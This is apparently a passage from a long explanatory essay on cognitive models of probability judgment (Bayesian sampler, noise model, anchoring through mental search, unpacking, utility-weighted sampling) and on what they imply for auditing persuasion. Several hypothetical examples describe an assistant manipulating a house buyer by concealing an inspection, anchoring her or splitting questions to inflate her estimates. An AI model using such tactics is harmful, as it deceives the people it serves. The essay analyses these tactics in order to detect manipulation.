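Lists also don't explain how tactics combine. Suppose experiments found that an alarmed tone and a vivid story each double the odds people put on a claim. If the house buyer starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, either tactic would take her to 89%. Both together would take her to 94% if the doublings multiply, or to 98% if the percentage points add. If the tone works only by bringing to mind the same flooded cellar as the story, she stays at 89%. With a tolerance of 10 points around 80%, the message passes only in the last case. Predicting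 which case holds requires a theory of how the tactics work.

Finally, a list misses any tactic that isn't on it. In the policy conversations, the model given only a goal used a listed tactic in fewer than one in eleven responses, yet 46% of its opponents changed sides, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. The difference may be due to honest argument, the back-and-forth of a conversation, or a tactic that isn't among the eight. The eight don't include leaving out evidence for the other side, although the researchers had told the model to argue for only one side.

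Defenders of catalogs can reply that researchers can extend them, for example by adding the omission of evidence, and can attach a measured effect to every entry, as medical handbooks do for drugs. This answers the objection about magnitudes in principle, and no rival model improves on a good experiment that tests the tactic in question.

However, the effects vary widely. Compared with the cards, a model with the same kind of instructions roughly tripled the odds of changing sides in finance but, if anything, lowered them in health. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Knowing more about the individual may not make the effects much easier to predict. When Shen and colleagues gave four language models each participant's demographics and personality scores, only one model's forecasts of belief change improved noticeably,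 and their correlation with the actual changes rose only from 0.38 to 0.42.

Researchers can't feasibly measure every case separately. Eight tactics have 255 possible combinations, which makes 2,295 cases across three domains and three countries. The DeepMind study had about 6,800 people talk to an AI model, or roughly three for each case. Researchers would have to estimate most cases from similar ones, and would need assumptions about which cases are similar. A catalog with effect sizes, conditions and a rule for combining entries would be a human model, and would no longer have the advantage of not needing a theory.

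The catalog could then also supply a rough benchmark. If two tactics had each doubled the house buyer's odds and she ended at 94%, an auditor could divide her odds by four and conclude that she would have reached 80% without them. However, if the assistant had also concealed a second inspection that found the boiler sound, and omission was not in the catalog, the auditor would still arrive at 80% and miss the effect of the omission.

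## The Bayesian sampler: probability judgments from a few mental samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) assume in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people can't look up a probability in their own minds and have to rely on mental samples. They derive both the conjunction fallacy and conservatism (probability judgments that stay too near one half) from one sampling procedure, and give a formula for the size of each. A catalog of biases lists the two separately, with no way to calculate either.

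Their example is the coconut shy, a fairground stall where visitors throw balls at coconuts balanced on sticks. Someone who wonders how likely she is to knock one off can recall past throws, or imagine a few, and count how many succeed. Several older findings fit this account. For example, words that begin with K seem more common than they are because they make up too much of the sample. In other experiments, people learn that one of two answers is right 70% of the time. They would do best by always choosing it, but many choose it only about 70% of the time, as they would if they based each choice on a single mental sample. They choose it more often when the rewards are higher, which suggests they draw more samples.

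### From a count to a probability

Dividing the number of successes by the number of samples gives extreme estimates when there are few samples. By this method, someone who has lost the lottery every week would conclude that she can't win. Large samples would solve the problem, but Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 draws to have 1,000 to 1 odds of being within two percentage points of the true probability.

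In the Bayesian sampler, a person corrects the count instead. Her subjective probability of an event, P, is the share of samples in which it would occur if she could draw from memory or imagination forever. She has no direct access to P, so she draws N independent samples and counts the number S in which the event occurs.

She also has a prior belief about what P might be, before she draws anything. Zhu and colleagues represent it with a Beta(β, β) distribution, which is a symmetric curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. When β is 1 the curve is flat, so every probability is equally plausible. When β is below 1, probabilities near 0 and 1 are more plausible than those in the middle. Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta(β + S, β + N − S) distribution, and she reports its mean:

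report = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

The effect is the same as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. Suppose the house buyer pictures five rusty boilers and all five fail. With β at 1 she reports 6/7, or 86%, instead of 100%.

The buyer uses the same generic prior for every question, whether it is about boilers or elections. Statisticians have argued for different values of β. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace used 1, Harold Jeffreys used 0.5, and J. B. S. Haldane's prior takes β toward 0, which brings back the uncorrected frequency. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from everyday language. They combined how often British texts use phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" with the probabilities that people attach to those phrases, and the best fit was a β of 0.27. With that value, a buyer who pictures five failures in five samples reports a 95% probability of failure.

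Because the samples are random, the same person will give different answers if someone asks her again. The count S has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P), so her reports have

mean = (NP + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = NP(1 − P) / (N + 2β)²

For a subjective probability of 0.8, ten samples and a β of 1, the mean report is (8 + 1)/12 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is (√1.6)/12 ≈ 0.105.

The uncorrected frequency would average exactly 0.8, but it varies more from one occasion to the next. Its typical error is 12.6 percentage points, while the corrected report has a typical error of 11.7, even though it is 5 points too low on average. The gain is much larger in smaller samples. If all values of P are equally common, correcting the count reduces the typical error from 41 points to 24 with one sample, and from 12.9 to 11.8 with ten. Zhu and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the correction helps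 most with one to four samples, provided that the prior is close to the actual distribution of probabilities. The correction can also increase the error. If P is 0.98, ten samples give an average report of 90%, which is 8 points too low. That bias alone is larger than the typical error of the uncorrected frequency (4.4 points).

### Conservatism and incoherence

The formula for the mean is easier to read in terms of a single number d:

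mean = (1 − 2d)P + d, where d = β / (N + 2β)

With ten samples and a β of 1, d is 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points. The person reports 8% for an event that never occurs in their samples, 92% for one that always occurs, and an average of 50% for one with a subjective probability of 50%. This pull toward 50% is conservatism, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows. Zhu and colleagues object to calling it a bias. Ten failures in ten imagined throws don't prove that success is impossible, so a person who updates properly should allow for some chance of it.

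The same formula implies that people's probability judgments will be incoherent. Suppose the house buyer's subjective probability that the boiler will fail is 80%, divided equally among four causes, such as a leak and a broken pump. With the same ten samples and a β of 1, she reports 75% on average for failure. For each cause, her subjective probability is 20% and her average report is 25%, so the four reports add up to 100%. Dividing the same 80% among more causes would raise the total by d for each cause added. An assistant could make failure look certain without giving her any evidence, by asking about each cause separately and adding up her answers.

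A claim and its negation are an exception, because one moves down by as much as the other moves up. The model predicts that 80% and 20% become 75% and 25%, which still add up to 100% on average. This prediction often holds, but not always. In *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*, Tee, Sundh and colleagues discuss experiments in which people's answers moved toward a value other than one half, which a symmetric prior can't explain.

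Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the Dutch book argument that incoherent judgments expose a person to exploitation, but reply that someone who draws fresh samples for every question can't be fully coherent anyway. Even if she reported plain frequencies, her answers on any particular occasion wouldn't add up, because each would come from a different sample. She would be coherent only on average, and they think it sensible to give up that average coherence for greater accuracy.

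But limited sampling doesn't force her to make this trade. For two events A and B, she could add β imaginary instances to each of the four possible combinations (both, only A, only B, neither). Zhu and colleagues show that her report for A would then be (S + 2β)/(N + 4β) and her report for "A and B" would be (S + β)/(N + 4β). These formulas are hardly more difficult, and they make her coherent on average if she draws the same number of samples for every question, but people's answers don't follow them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a single rule is more robust because it is often unclear whether a question concerns one event or a combination. For example, it may be unclear whether knocking the coconut off the stick counts if the coconut breaks. This explanation is a guess, and they concede that someone who knows what she is judging could use a better prior than the generic one.

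### The conjunction fallacy

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, people read a description of a woman, and many rate her as more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The generic prior alone doesn't make the average rating for the combination higher, because it moves both ratings by the same rule, which preserves their order. Zhu and colleagues therefore also assume that people get through fewer instances in the same amount of time when judging a conjunction, because they have to check two things about each instance.

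Suppose that the woman is a bank teller in 10% of a person's imagined instances and both a bank teller and a feminist in 8%. With a β of 1, the average reports are:

| Judgment | Subjective probability | Samples | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 10% | 10 | 17% |
| Bank teller and feminist | 8% | 10 | 15% |
| Bank teller and feminist | 8% | 2 | 29% |

With only two samples, the calculation for the conjunction is (0.16 + 1)/4, or 0.29. The prior has more weight when there are fewer samples, so it pulls the estimate of the smaller probability closer to one half and above the estimate of the larger one. Even with ten samples for each judgment, random variation alone would give the conjunction the higher estimate about 28% of the time. With two samples for the conjunction, this rises to about 78%.

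The model also predicts when the fallacy should be rare. If a person thinks the woman is 50% likely to be a bank teller, the person's average report for that is 50%, well above the 29% for the conjunction. Experimenters have found pairs of events for which people commit the fallacy less often than chance. This is hard to reconcile with a rival theory in which people average the probabilities of the two parts, because an average is never lower than the smaller part.

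The number of samples for conjunctions is a free parameter, so the explanation is less impressive than the arithmetic makes it look. The assumption that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions has some independent support, since their estimates of conjunctions vary more from one occasion to the next than their estimates of single events. A harder problem is that people commit the fallacy more often when they choose which of two statements is more likely than when they estimate each probability. Someone comparing two statements could easily use the same samples for both, and then the conjunction could never seem more likely. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their earlier samples, and that they draw fewer when they don't have to produce a number, but they didn't test either idea.

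### Probability theory plus noise

A rival model explains the same biases without any prior. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people estimate probabilities by counting remembered events, but misread some of their memories. Each memory has a flag that shows whether the event occurred, and there is a probability d that the person reads the flag wrongly. She counts a true occurrence correctly with probability 1 − d and counts a non-occurrence as an occurrence with probability d. Her average estimate is therefore

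(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

This is the same as the average report in the Bayesian sampler when d equals β/(N + 2β), which Zhu and colleagues call the bridge condition. If the house buyer misreads one memory in twelve, a subjective probability of 80% becomes an average report of 75%, as it does with ten samples and a β of 1. A later version of the noise model raises the misreading rate for conjunctions, which has the same effect on average reports as drawing fewer samples. In the bank teller example, the rate would have to rise from 1/12 to 1/4 to match the effect of the smaller sample.

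Costello and Watts also found strong evidence that the biases are related. By the laws of probability, the probabilities of A and of B must add up to the same total as those of "A and B" and "A or B". People's estimates of all four are typically biased, but when Costello and Watts subtracted the second total from the first, the biases almost exactly canceled on average. Their model predicts this because each estimate contains the same d, which is added twice and subtracted twice. If people used a separate shortcut for each judgment, the errors would cancel only by coincidence. The Bayesian sampler makes the same prediction, so this result supports both models equally.

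The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a boiler will fail given that it has rust. In the noise model, a person goes through her memories of all boilers, counts those that she reads as both rusty and failing, and divides by the number that she reads as rusty. She can misread either flag, so the average estimate of A given B is

[(1 − 2d)²P(A and B) + d(1 − 2d)(P(A) + P(B)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d)P(B) + d]

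In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only rusty boilers from the start and then applies the usual correction. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is far more efficient, because most of the boilers she would otherwise imagine are irrelevant to the question.

With d at 1/12 and the probabilities from the inspection (50% for failure, 37.5% for rust, 30% for both), the sampler predicts an average report of 75% for failure given rust, and the noise model predicts 70%. The gap grows when the events are rare and closely linked. Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both. The probability of ice given frost is again 80%, so the sampler again predicts 75%, but the noise model predicts 46% because the person misreads many frost-free days as frosty. If the two events are independent, the models agree.

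The models also predict different distributions of answers. Misreading samples changes the count itself, so a person can still report 0% or 100%. The Bayesian sampler applies its correction after the count, which keeps every answer away from 0% and 100%.

### The two experiments of 2020

Zhu and colleagues used these differences to test the models with questions about the weather in England. In one experiment, 59 people from the University of Warwick's student research panel judged two pairs of descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". The researchers chose descriptions that were closely linked within each pair, with the first pair improbable and the second probable. For each pair, participants answered 20 questions about single events, conjunctions, disjunctions ("or" questions) and conditional probabilities, giving percentages from 0 to 100. They answered all 40 questions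 three times.

The main test combined people's answers in ways that should give zero. For example, the probability of ice should equal the probability of ice on frosty days times the probability of frost, plus the probability of ice on other days times the probability of no frost. The noise model predicts that people's answers will satisfy this equation on average. The Bayesian sampler predicts a positive discrepancy for linked events that are improbable and a negative one for linked events that are probable. In the example with 10% icy days, the predicted discrepancy is about 4 percentage points. Seven of the eight combinations differed significantly from zero, all in the direction the sampler predicts.

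The researchers also fitted the models to each participant's average answers, with a penalty for extra parameters. The Bayesian sampler fitted 40 participants best, the noise model 18, and plain frequencies one. All three models fitted badly for disjunctions with one negation, such as "icy or not frosty". Participants may have taken "or" to introduce another name for the same weather, since "icy" and "frosty" mean almost the same thing. When the researchers left out the disjunctions, the counts were 37, 20 and 2.

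The other experiment had 84 participants and used the same design. Zhu and colleagues analyzed two pairs of only mildly related events, "cold" and "rainy", and "windy" and "cloudy". The combinations were close to zero for both pairs. The noise model predicts exactly zero, and for such pairs the sampler predicts deviations from zero too small for the experiment to detect, so this result favors neither model. In the fits to average answers, the sampler did best for 52 participants and the noise model for 32. The researchers ran this experiment first, before they realized that closely linked events would distinguish the models better.

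Fits to the individual answers were mixed. Zhu and colleagues measured how far they would have to shift each model's predicted answers to match the real ones. With at most 17 samples allowed per judgment, the sampler fitted significantly more people than the noise model did in both experiments. With a much higher limit, the models did about equally well in the experiment with 59 participants. In the experiment with 84, the noise model fitted significantly more people once the limit reached 24 samples.

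The Bayesian sampler can produce consistent answers only by drawing many samples, which removes its bias, whereas the noise model can produce answers that are both consistent and biased. Rounding may explain part of the consistency in people's answers. Many people answer in multiples of five or ten, which makes their answers look more consistent than they are.

The noise model's worse fit to average answers may also come from how it handles conditional probabilities rather than from the idea of noise. Zhu and colleagues point out that its supporters could assume that people recall only frosty days when asked about frosty days, and misread some of them. This version would predict the same average answers as the Bayesian sampler for every question in the experiments. The average answers are therefore better evidence about how people handle conditional probabilities than about whether a prior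 or faulty memory makes their judgments conservative.

### Estimating the number of samples

Average answers also can't show how many samples a person draws. They depend on β and N only through d, which stays the same if both are multiplied by the same number. All the people in this table report 75% on average when their subjective probability is 80%:

| Samples (N) | β | Mean report | Standard deviation |
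|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 75% | 19 points |
| 5 | 0.5 | 75% | 15 points |
| 10 | 1 | 75% | 11 points |
| 100 | 10 | 75% | 3 points |

Their answers vary by very different amounts, however, so a researcher can estimate N by asking the same question several times. An early attempt, *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?*, found fewer than ten samples under both models. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, developed the method further. If m is a person's mean answer to a question, the Bayesian sampler implies that

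variance = [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)] / N

A plot of the variance against m(1 − m) should therefore be a straight line with a slope of 1/N. The line should meet the vertical axis below zero, and the distance below gives d and then β. In the noise model, the term with d is missing and the line goes through zero. (This applies to the version in which people draw a sample of memories. Costello and Watts originally had them count every memory, which makes the variance the same for all events.)

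Both models predict that a person's answers will be too high for an event that never occurs in her samples, but only the model in which she misreads memories predicts that they will vary. In the Bayesian sampler, she always counts zero and reports β/(N + 2β). If she misreads memories, she counts a few false occurrences on some occasions and none on others.

Sundh and colleagues applied the method to the two experiments from 2020 and to two new ones, one again about weather and the other about future events, such as an early British election. Every participant answered each question three times.

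| Experiment | Participants | Estimated N | Estimated β | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, closely linked weather | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.076 |
| 2020, other weather pairs | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.047 |
| New, weather | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.080 |
| New, future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.041 |

The line met the axis below zero in all four experiments, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The estimates of β are also close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had derived from language. The estimates of N are much lower than those from the earlier fits to individual answers, which had medians of 10 and 48. To test which method was more accurate, Sundh and colleagues simulated people who drew known numbers of samples, from 1 to 250. Their method was off by 7 on average, compared with 20 for the earlier one. If people draw only three to seven samples, they are in the range where the Bayesian sampler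 also fitted individual answers better.

This is the most direct evidence that people adjust their answers after counting, but three answers per question give only a rough estimate of variance. The result was statistically significant for only 76 of the 323 participants individually, though simulations suggest that this is about what one should expect from so little data. The method also assumes that people draw fresh samples each time. A participant who remembered and repeated her previous answer would appear to draw more samples than she did. Misreading memories doesn't change the position of the line, so people may do that as well as use a prior. Sundh and colleagues acknowledge that models with noise on a log-odds scale can produce a similar pattern for some parameter values. Nearly all the participants came from one British university.

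*The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) provides free software that computes the predictions of the Bayesian sampler and of related models in which each mental sample depends on the one before. Later reanalyses have compared the Bayesian sampler with a model based on quantum probability.

### From judging a probability to changing a belief

The Bayesian sampler models how people judge a probability, but it takes the subjective probability P as given, so it needs additions before it can predict how a message changes a belief. If an assistant tells the house buyer about the rust, the model can predict what she will report once her subjective probability is 80%, but it doesn't explain why the rust should move her from 50% to 80% or predict whether it will. The conditional questions in the experiments don't show this either, because they asked participants to suppose that a day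 was frosty and gave them no new evidence about the weather. Sundh and colleagues say they study conservatism in judgments, not in how people revise their estimates after receiving evidence. Costello and Watts likewise say that their original model doesn't involve Bayes' theorem.

The two kinds of conservatism, cautious reporting and underuse of evidence, are easy to confuse. Suppose the buyer uses the rust in full and reaches a subjective probability of 80%, but draws only three samples and has a β of 1. She then reports 68% on average, almost the same as the 67% reported by someone who gave the rust half its proper weight. A checker who saw only that number couldn't tell which had happened. Questions about nearly certain events would help, because a person who reports cautiously will also avoid 0% and 100% when she has received no new evidence.

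The randomness of individual answers is another problem for a manipulation specification. With ten samples and a β of 1, a buyer with a subjective probability of 80% gives an answer outside 70% to 90% about 43% of the time. A rule with a tolerance of 10 points would flag all those answers, even if the assistant only reported the rust accurately. The systematic error is much smaller, at most 4 to 8 points at the values of d that Sundh and colleagues estimated, so the checker could avoid most false alarms by averaging many answers.

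Researchers can add belief change to a sampling model by specifying what people sample from after they receive evidence. Castillo and colleagues describe an example by Bruckner, Nassar, Li and Eppinger, in which participants placed a bucket to catch bags dropped by a helicopter hidden behind clouds. The bags scattered around the helicopter's position, and the helicopter sometimes moved, so a bag that landed far away could be due to chance or to the helicopter moving. In the model, a person draws a small batch of samples from the Bayesian posterior over the helicopter's position. If the average of the batch predicts the data about as well as her old belief, she stops and repeats her previous answer. Otherwise, she adopts the new average and draws another batch.

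This model can explain why people sometimes ignore new evidence completely, which the Bayesian sampler alone cannot. But the researchers could write down the posterior because they had designed the task and knew how the bags scattered. To do the same for the house buyer, they would need to specify how an assistant's message changes the boilers she imagines, including the effect of a vivid story that carries no evidence.

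## Anchoring and cueing effects from a short mental search

A vivid story can change which boilers the house buyer imagines if each one she imagines depends on the one before. The Bayesian sampler leaves this out because it assumes mental samples are independent. But a mind would have to know, at least implicitly, how probable every hypothesis is to draw independent samples. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues point out in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) that sampling was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. They and others have turned to models in which a person compares only two hypotheses at a time.

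### From one hypothesis to the next

These models use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that statisticians developed for probability distributions too complicated to calculate in full. In *Noise in Cognition* (2025), Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a person working out what an image shows. She starts with one hypothesis, perhaps a cheetah, and makes a small random change to it, perhaps to a leopard. If the leopard is more probable, she moves to it. If it is less probable, she moves with a probability equal to the leopard's probability divided by the cheetah's, so she accepts a hypothesis half as probable half the time. If she doesn't move, she counts the cheetah again. She then repeats the process from her current hypothesis.

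In the long run, under mild conditions, she visits each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. She never has to add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses, which is what makes exact Bayesian inference hard.

Suppose the house buyer wonders what a boiler repair would cost. Given everything she knows, the right probabilities are 10% for $200, 20% for $400, 40% for $600, 20% for $800 and 10% for $1,000. An assistant has just asked whether the bill will be more or less than $1,000, so she starts there. At each step she considers either the next amount up or the next amount down, with equal probability, and stays where she is if there is no amount in that direction. From $1,000 she moves to $800 half the time. From $800 she accepts every proposed move to $600, which is twice as probable, but only half of the proposed moves back to $1,000, which is half as probable.

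Her average position after n steps is

average = $600 + $400 × 0.75ⁿ

The correct average is $600, and each step removes a quarter of the remaining gap. Her estimate averages $900 after one step, $695 after five and $623 after ten. If the assistant had asked about $200 instead, it would average $505 after five steps. Because of anchoring, the two questions lead to answers $190 apart, although neither contained any information about the cost of repairs.

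Statisticians deal with the problem by running the algorithm for a long time and throwing away the early samples, which they call burn-in. Someone who answers within a few seconds may have only early samples.

Some independent evidence suggests that people's thoughts move this way. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants named people's heights at random. Successive heights were too close together for a random sequence, and participants kept going up or down for too long. Algorithms of this family that ran several searches at once matched the sequences best. Running several searches also helps when the probable hypotheses form separate clusters, because a single search that moves in small steps can get stuck in one cluster. But the participants said long sequences aloud, which may differ from what people do silently before giving a single answer.

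### When to stop

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a seemingly random number and asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members. People then estimated the actual percentage, and their estimates were biased toward the number. The apparent randomness matters because a number from a knowledgeable source can be evidence. If an assistant mentions $1,000, the house buyer may reasonably take it as a hint about what repairs cost.

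Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, found that a mental search can support reasonably accurate decisions long before its starting point stops influencing the answer. When time is valuable, the best strategy may therefore be to stop while the answer is still biased. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) developed this into a full model in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*.

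The argument is easiest to follow if each step removes a fixed fraction of the error, as in the repair example. Let e be the starting error, r the fraction that remains after each step, and c the cost of a step in the same units as the error. The total cost of stopping after n steps is

total cost = e·rⁿ + c·n

After n steps, one more step reduces the error by e·rⁿ(1 − r), so it is worth taking only if the reduction is more than c. Suppose the buyer is estimating a probability, her starting value is 0.3 too high, each step leaves 80% of the error, and c is 0.01. The ninth step reduces the error by slightly more than 0.01 and the tenth by only 0.008, so she should stop after nine, with her estimate still 0.04 too high. If c is 0.02, she should stop after five, with an error of about 0.10.

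| Steps | Remaining error | Total cost at 0.01 a step | Total cost at 0.02 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.148 | 0.198 |
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.220 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.203 | 0.403 |

She can't check the remaining error without knowing the answer, so she has to choose the number of steps based on how far off her starting values usually are. If an unusually extreme anchor puts her 0.6 too high and she still takes nine steps, the remaining error doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. If she had known how extreme the anchor was, she would have taken twelve steps and brought the error back to 0.04. This simple version of the model therefore predicts that extreme anchors have larger effects, but only because people don't realize how extreme the anchors are.

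Lieder and colleagues report that their model accounts for ten findings about anchoring, including why motivating people to be accurate helps more in some cases than in others. The model explains why a person stops early but takes her starting point as given, which leaves open the objection that a rational person wouldn't start from a number she knows to be random. Zhu and colleagues suggest that she starts there because she has to consider the number to answer whether the percentage is higher or lower, and she then reuses the same samples for her estimate instead of spending effort on new ones.

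If people weigh time against error, they should adjust less when delay is penalized more heavily. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this in an experiment on numerical estimation and concluded that people adapt how many adjustments they make so as to balance speed and accuracy nearly optimally. Evidence from other ways of limiting people's thinking is less consistent. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites earlier work in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less and showed a stronger anchoring effect, but in its own study, grogginess after waking up at night didn't magnify the bias.

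Some explanations of anchoring don't involve a search. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* (2026) treats anchoring as one of several biases that come from putting too much weight on initial beliefs. This could explain why people stick to their own first guess. It is less convincing for the United Nations experiment, where the participants didn't come up with the number themselves and had no reason to believe it.

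### Naming typical and atypical examples

The search can start from an example as well as a number. A question that names an example may start the search there, and this could change a probability judgment even when naming the example doesn't change the question's meaning.

For instance, an assistant could ask the house buyer how likely the boiler is to fail this year "from a leak or anything else", or how likely it is to fail "from a lightning strike or anything else". Both questions are about failure from any cause, so her answers should be equal. Psychologists call this kind of rewording unpacking.

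Suppose she imagines one of five futures, in which the boiler has a leak, has a worn pump, lasts with minor trouble, lasts with no trouble, or fails after a lightning strike. The first four have a probability of 24% each and lightning has 4%, so the probability of failure is 52%. Suppose also that each future in this list brings to mind only the one before it and the one after it. If she starts from the named example, takes five steps and reports the share of those five in which the boiler fails, her average answers are:

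| Question | Start of the search | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| "from a leak or anything else" | leak | 76% |
| "for any reason" | random | 52% |
| "from a lightning strike or anything else" | lightning | 35% |

When she starts from the leak, she moves to other common failures and spends a while considering them. When she starts from the lightning strike instead, she soon leaves it because it is so improbable, and the futures next to it are ones in which the boiler lasts. In this model, mentioning a far-fetched way for an event to happen makes the event seem less likely.

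Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman tested both predictions in *Where do hypotheses come from?* (2017). Participants saw the name of one object in a scene and judged how likely the scene was to contain any of a set of other objects. The researchers used a database of real scenes to find which objects tend to occur together. They varied the question by naming a few members of the set, either typical or atypical of such a scene, followed by a catch-all phrase for the rest. Typical examples raised participants' estimates and atypical examples lowered them, as the model predicts.

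Both effects appeared in the same task, which is significant. The Bayesian sampler's generic correction can make separate estimates for several causes add up to too much, but here people answered one question about the whole set, and the correction would be the same whichever examples the question named. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that independent samples can't explain either effect.

Dasgupta and colleagues also expected time pressure and mental load to change the size of the effects, since both should shorten the search. The results only partly confirmed this, so the evidence that examples influence judgments is stronger than the evidence that a short search is the cause.

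The same model reproduces several other effects that matter for persuasion. In the weak evidence effect, a weak argument for a claim makes people believe it less than no argument would. In the dud alternative effect, people become more confident in the leading explanation when someone adds implausible rivals to it. Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that people come close to the Bayesian answer when they can see all the hypotheses, but deviate from it when they have to think of hypotheses themselves. An assistant that listed the boiler's five possible futures might therefore leave the buyer with a better estimate than one that mentioned only the leak.

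To calculate the size of an unpacking effect, you need to know which hypotheses lead to which. I chose the order of the five futures above to make the effect visible, and a different order would give different percentages.

### One search behind many kinds of answers

The autocorrelated Bayesian sampler of Zhu and colleagues combines a local search with the generic prior of the Bayesian sampler. "Autocorrelated" means each sample tends to resemble the ones before it. In their simulations, this reduced the effective number of samples to about 17% of the actual number, so a hundred imagined boilers would be about as informative as 17 independent draws.

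The main example is a task in which 24 dots flash on a screen. A person draws mental samples of how many dots there were, and the model derives six kinds of behavior from these samples. Suppose her first five samples are 26, 24, 23, 24 and 22, and the prior adds one imaginary sample to each side of a yes-or-no question.

| Question | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that there were more than 25 dots? | share of samples above 25, with the prior | 2/7, or 29% |
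| How many dots were there? | latest sample | 22 |
| What range are you 60% sure of? | second-lowest to second-highest sample | 23 to 24 |
| Were there more than 25? | stop when one side leads by two samples | no, after four samples |
| How confident are you in that choice? | share of samples on the chosen side, with the prior | 4/6, or 67% |

The sixth behavior is response time, which depends on how many samples the person draws. For a choice, this number varies because she samples until one option leads by a set amount, such as two. If the first two samples agree, she stops with 75% confidence. If she needs a hundred samples to get a lead of two, the split is 51 to 49 and her confidence is 51%. This fits the finding that people are more confident in choices they make quickly. However, when experimenters ask for accuracy instead of speed, people are slower and more confident. In the model,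 this happens because they wait for a larger lead.

The model also explains why errors are slower than correct choices in some tasks and faster in others. In hard tasks that emphasize accuracy, a search that starts on the wrong side can stay there, drawing similar samples, and end in a slow error. In easy tasks that emphasize speed, errors are quick because people lean toward whichever answer was right last time and need fewer samples to repeat it.

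The rule for ranges makes people overconfident. With five independent samples, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest contains the true value only a third of the time on average, not 60%. But if an experimenter supplies the range, a person can count how many samples fall inside it, which gives the right answer on average. In experiments, people likewise produce ranges that are far too narrow but rate someone else's ranges fairly accurately. Anyone who measures beliefs to check for manipulation would have to allow for this, since the house buyer could look overconfident about the repair bill merely because of how the question was asked.

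A comparison question can pull estimates toward the number it mentions or push them away. Zhu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the true number of dots was between 21 and 30. Asking people to compare it with 75.5 raised their estimates toward that number, but asking about 25.5 pushed their estimates away from it. The model predicts both effects. A distant number biases the samples because the search starts there. With a nearby number, the search stops only once the samples clearly favor one side, so the samples used for the estimate lie too far to that side.

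Removing the model's assumptions one at a time showed which ones mattered. With independent samples, the model no longer produced anchoring, slow errors or the effects of typical and atypical examples. With a fixed number of samples, it no longer produced the push away from nearby numbers. Without the prior, it couldn't produce conservatism or the conjunction fallacy. Only the full model reproduced all the effects.

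This is an impressive range for one mechanism, but the tests were mostly qualitative. Zhu and colleagues checked whether effects went in the right direction under one consistent set of parameters, and they say they weren't trying to build a comprehensive quantitative model of any one task. They also didn't simulate the effects of typical and atypical examples, because that requires assumptions about where the hypotheses lie and how probable they are. A manipulation specification with a tolerance of 10 points needs a model that predicts the size of effects as well as their direction.

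### Do extreme outcomes come to mind more often?

A search can also be biased toward what matters most instead of what is nearest. Suppose a boiler has a 1% chance of flooding the house and causing $20,000 of damage, and a 30% chance of an ordinary breakdown that costs $500. If the house buyer imagines five futures in proportion to their probability, she has a 95% chance of never thinking of the flood, though it accounts for more than half of her expected loss ($200 of $350).

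Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed in 2018 that people avoid such oversights by utility-weighted sampling, in which outcomes come to mind more often when more is at stake. In a simple version, the buyer imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability times its cost, so floods make up 57% of her samples. To avoid overrating floods, she must count each imagined one only one-fortieth as much as an ordinary breakdown. If she skips that correction when someone asks how common floods are, her answer will be much too high. This would explain part of the availability bias. Lieder (2020) argues that this bias, like anchoring, reflects a rational use of limited time.

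Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*. Across two experiments, 103 people saw eight pairs of gambles. One pair was a certain £2 and a gamble with a 1% chance of £101 and a 99% chance of £1. For each pair, participants spent two minutes typing outcomes as if the gambles were being played repeatedly, then chose which gamble they would rather play. They produced about 25 outcomes per gamble. The researchers excluded six people who mostly typed only the highest prize.

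Participants produced rare outcomes too often and common ones too seldom. According to the fitted lines, an outcome with a 1% probability made up about 7% of responses in one experiment and 11% in the other, while an outcome with an 80% probability made up about 70% and 66%. After controlling for probability, an outcome's value made no significant difference to how often participants produced it, and an extra £100 went with a change of less than one percentage point. Participants produced large prizes too often, but apparently because large prizes were usually rare.

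The bias was also absent from the first outcome people typed for each gamble, which closely followed the true probabilities. The bias developed as they typed more outcomes, perhaps because they avoided repeating themselves. This matters for quick decisions, which may depend on only the first few samples.

Utility-weighted sampling may still be right about larger stakes. Its standard examples include fatal accidents, whereas the largest prize in these experiments was £256, participants received only 5% of their winnings, and nobody could lose money. People may also type outcomes differently from how they imagine them, but the typed outcomes still improved predictions of which gamble people would choose, from 67% to 72% accuracy in one experiment and from 78% to 80% in the other.

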